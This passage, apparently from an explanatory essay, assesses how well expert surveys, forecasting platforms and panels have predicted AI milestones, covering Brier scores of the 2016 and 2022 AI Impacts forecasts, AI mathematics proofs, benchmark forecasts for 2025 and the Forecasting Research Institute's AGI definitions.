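A result from the following month fits the wording more clearly. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Proof-checking software accepted a formal version. This is strong evidence that AI has met the milestone, about 23 years before the date respondents gave.

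Different rules would give a different date for the same achievement. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), that accepts only Millennium problems and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Under those rules, the Riemann proof cannot count until a journal publishes it, which may take years.

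The remaining mathematics milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" find and prove theorems fit for top journals. It sounds easier than solving a famous problem, and the 2023 respondents expected it sooner, in 2045. Producing results routinely is no longer much of an obstacle. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026) that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question about waves that had been open since 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

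To meet this milestone, a system has to decide for itself what is worth proving, and choose well enough to interest a top journal. The three famous proofs don't show that AI can do this, because mathematicians had posed those problems long before AI solved them. Some of OpenAI's hundreds of results might, depending on who chose the questions and how many of the answers top journals would accept. The milestone is probably feasible by the survey's definition, which gives a leading lab a year to get it working, but the case is less clear than for the unsolved-problem milestone.

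The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about 15 years before it proved publishable theorems, and to solve an unsolved math problem five years after the theorems. By December 2026, the unsolved problem had the strongest claim of the three to have been met. One likely reason is that software can check a proof line by line, which helps in training a system and judging its work, whereas there is no comparable test for a novel.

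## How accurate the predictions were

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Giving a 50% chance to an event that happens scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Giving it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, but if the event doesn't happen, the same 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Confident mistakes therefore worsen a forecaster's average a lot.

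A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened. One who picked at random among the survey's three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) would average about 0.36.

### Scoring the 2016 list

Levermore (2023), the same PatrickL who compared the survey's two framings, scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", a lab has up to a year to do a task, so Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved by 6.5 years. The forecasts were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, rounded down. For example, if the median respondent expected a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, the forecast for 5.5 years counted as 10%.

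The experts scored 0.21. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be done by then and judged that ten were, though anything from 7 to 15 seemed plausible. To check whether the experts' predictions were generally too early or too late, Levermore also scored altered versions of their forecasts. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening every wait by the same factor worsened it to 0.29.

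The first version of the post gave the experts a score of 0.19, before Levermore reversed two verdicts, and one copy of the revised post gives both 0.26 and 0.27 for the longer waits. Recalculating from the published table gives 0.21 for the actual forecasts and between 0.24 and 0.27 for the altered ones, depending on how one rounds chances below 10%. The experts' own dates still score best, but by a smaller margin than with the 0.29 figure.

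Someone who expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the experts' 0.21. The experts were nearly right about the total, but their views on which tasks would come first barely improved their score. They did have some sense of the order, since half of the eight tasks they considered at least 50% likely were done, compared with a quarter of the rest. But six of the finished tasks counted as only 10% likely, and those six misses make up about 70% of the experts' score.

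### The essay and the Python program

Levermore found no public case of a high school history essay written entirely by AI that earned high marks, and so counted that milestone as unmet. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, one reader reported asking a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the standard.

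Counting the essay as met raises the experts' score to 0.24, barely better than always predicting 50%. The score rises this much because Levermore's method rounds the forecasts. The median respondent gave the essay an even chance by 2023, which was seven years away and just beyond the 5.5-year cut-off, so the method treats the forecast as 10%. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives 38% instead. Doing this for every task gives a score of about 0.22, whether or not the essay counts as met.

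The dispute over the Python milestone is about what "given" means. The task is to write code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. In the full description published by Grace and colleagues, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models' training data includes many quicksort programs. If "given" covers training data, the models have not met the milestone, and the experts' score improves to 0.19. Levermore counted it as met, which makes sense if "given" covers only what the system receives when it starts the task.

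A single verdict can move the score by 0.025, which is about the gap between the experts' score and those of some altered forecasts. The score supports only the modest conclusion that the 2016 panel had no large bias towards early or late dates over the first six years.

### The 2016 and 2022 panels

Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with those from 2022 and reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 panel. Six tasks came sooner than the median respondent had expected and six came later, though Alexander's table shows eight late tasks if misses of a year or less are counted. Only Angry Birds had passed the date by which respondents were 90% sure of success.

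The 2022 panel did much worse. Alexander judged that AI had done nine of the tasks by 2023, and respondents had predicted a later date for all nine. AI had done three of them before the survey went out. It beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. By 2021 it had also sorted unfamiliar images into groups and written the Python code, both of which respondents expected in 2025. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, completed five more tasks that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

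Alexander's explanation is that experts who have no detailed model of a problem name a number of years that sounds reasonable. They could say "about six years" in either 2016 or 2022 to mean that a task is hard but not hopeless. Between the surveys, the median task's predicted date slipped three years. It would have slipped six if experts had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

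Respondents seem to favour round numbers, but not always the same one. The median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. Those 16 ranged from poker, which AI had already mastered, to the Putnam mathematics competition, which the 2016 panel had put 35 years away. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that predictions stay a fixed number of years away, since most of its task dates were earlier than in 2016, though it used different wording.

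Respondents may have misjudged the finished tasks because they assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and concluded that the tasks must be harder than they sounded. Alexander replies that respondents also misjudged the ChatGPT tasks, which were not trick questions because nobody had done them when the survey closed.

But this reply depends on ChatGPT having met the milestones as written. Two of them require a system to answer questions better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet", and ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. Some respondents may have read the descriptions more strictly than the judges did, in which case part of the error comes from the scoring.

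### Were there too many early arrivals?

Alexander's comparison was also made too soon to reveal errors in both directions. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so by 2023 no task could have missed its date. A comparison in 2023 could reveal forecasts that were too late but not ones that were too early. The result of nine early arrivals and no late ones would therefore look just as one-sided even if the panel had erred equally in both directions.

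A fairer test uses the dates by which respondents gave AI a 10% chance of doing each task. Alexander found that AI did eight of the 32 tasks before those dates. If the probabilities were accurate, AI should beat the date on only about three tasks in total, and on fewer within a year of the survey. If the tasks were also independent, the chance of eight or more would be only about 1%.

The nine early tasks were not independent, because one product met five of them at once. Three of the nine were finished before the survey, so they show that respondents were poorly informed about the present, or confused by the question, rather than bad at predicting. Of the other 29 tasks in the survey, at least five arrived before their 10% dates, when at most about three would be expected. If the tasks were independent and the forecasts accurate, five or more would arrive that early about one time in six.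 The 2022 panel probably did expect slower progress than occurred, but the evidence is much weaker than nine early tasks and no late ones would suggest.

### The record in December 2026

The ten-year forecasts made in 2016 came due in mid-2026, but nobody appears to have published a scoring of them yet. Levermore's rule allows labs a year to demonstrate what was feasible, so a final count under that rule could not be made before mid-2027.

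The median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being done within ten years. On a provisional count, 11 of these have arguably been done (Levermore's ten and the school essay), although the wording of the two sorting tasks is still disputed. Four have no public success that fits the survey's wording: Go with a human amount of practice, StarCraft from video, Angry Birds and laundry. The other 13, including telephone banking, translation and assembling Lego, still need testing against their descriptions. If the forecasts were well judged, at least 14 of the 28 should be done. Only three of the untested tasks would need to succeed to reach 14, so the 50% forecasts may turn out to be about right.

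The 90% forecasts look worse. Respondents gave each of nine tasks a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. Four have been done, two are untested, and three (StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry) have no clear success. Even counting both untested tasks as successes, the total is six out of nine. Part of the shortfall may be due to labs' lack of interest in games, since StarCraft at least was probably feasible.

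Experts also predicted some milestones too late, most clearly in mathematics. The 2016 panel gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 15 years, but AI did so in less than ten. Levermore noted in 2023 that progress was ahead of the forecasts in text generation and coding, but behind them in games and robotics.

Most of the software and research tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 have dates still to come, but some already look feasible:

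- **Fine-tuning a language model.** Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance by 2028. The system only has to improve an open model's score on a chosen test, which is a low bar. By the end of 2025, AI agents scored above the human expert baseline on a set of machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning. The milestone was probably feasible by then.
- **Building a website that takes payments.** This had the same 2028 date. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% success. A simple site that uses an existing payment service is a job of roughly that size, so this was probably feasible too.
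- **Finding and patching a security flaw.** Respondents expected this within ten years. In 2025, AI systems in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA found and patched previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. The milestone requires a project with over 100,000 users, which many open-source projects have, so it has probably been met well ahead of schedule.
- **Replicating a machine learning study, or carrying out and writing up a new one.** Respondents put both more than ten years away. A new study must be good enough for a leading conference, so judging it requires expert reviewers. Scores on short, well-defined research problems cannot settle either milestone.

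### Forecasting named benchmarks

Asking about a specific test is one way to avoid arguments over wording. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's scores on five benchmarks and some of its wider effects for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI scored the results. Most of the 421 forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they differed from the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

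| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
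| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The others look less accurate when the expected gains are compared with the actual ones. Forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise by about 16 points, but they rose by 9. They expected scores on Cybench, a security test, to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. Some forecasters had thought that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny.

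Forecasters predicted test scores well but were furthest off on AI revenue. The starting revenue figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that revenue also grew nearly fivefold during the year, faster than most forecasters assumed.

Named measures can also change or disappear. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in four areas, but OpenAI dropped one of them, persuasion, in April 2025. It raised its rating in the other three, which forecasters had given chances of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. Still, readers can check most of these forecasts within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has already repeated the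 exercise.

### Letting a panel decide

Benchmarks cannot easily represent all the work in an economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that returned to the question of general AI with a tighter definition. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked whether most members of its own panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, rather than applying the definition directly.

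The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. The experts' date assumes that the event happens. Combining it with their median probability of 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only around 2057.

A panel's majority vote can settle a question that has no agreed test, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinions. Someone may answer 80% because they doubt that AGI will arrive or that the panel will recognise it.

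In an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. The institute corrected the report after the criticism.

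Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. With no lower option, the question might lead people to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The scenarios could still have anchored people's answers, which the institute could test by giving a random half of the panel a lower option.

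The 2026 question avoids the mix-up between votes and probabilities because respondents directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree. But their estimates may take decades to check. In the same survey, respondents also forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3. Mythos had already passed the public's forecast before the survey closed in May, reaching 3 hours and 6 minutes.
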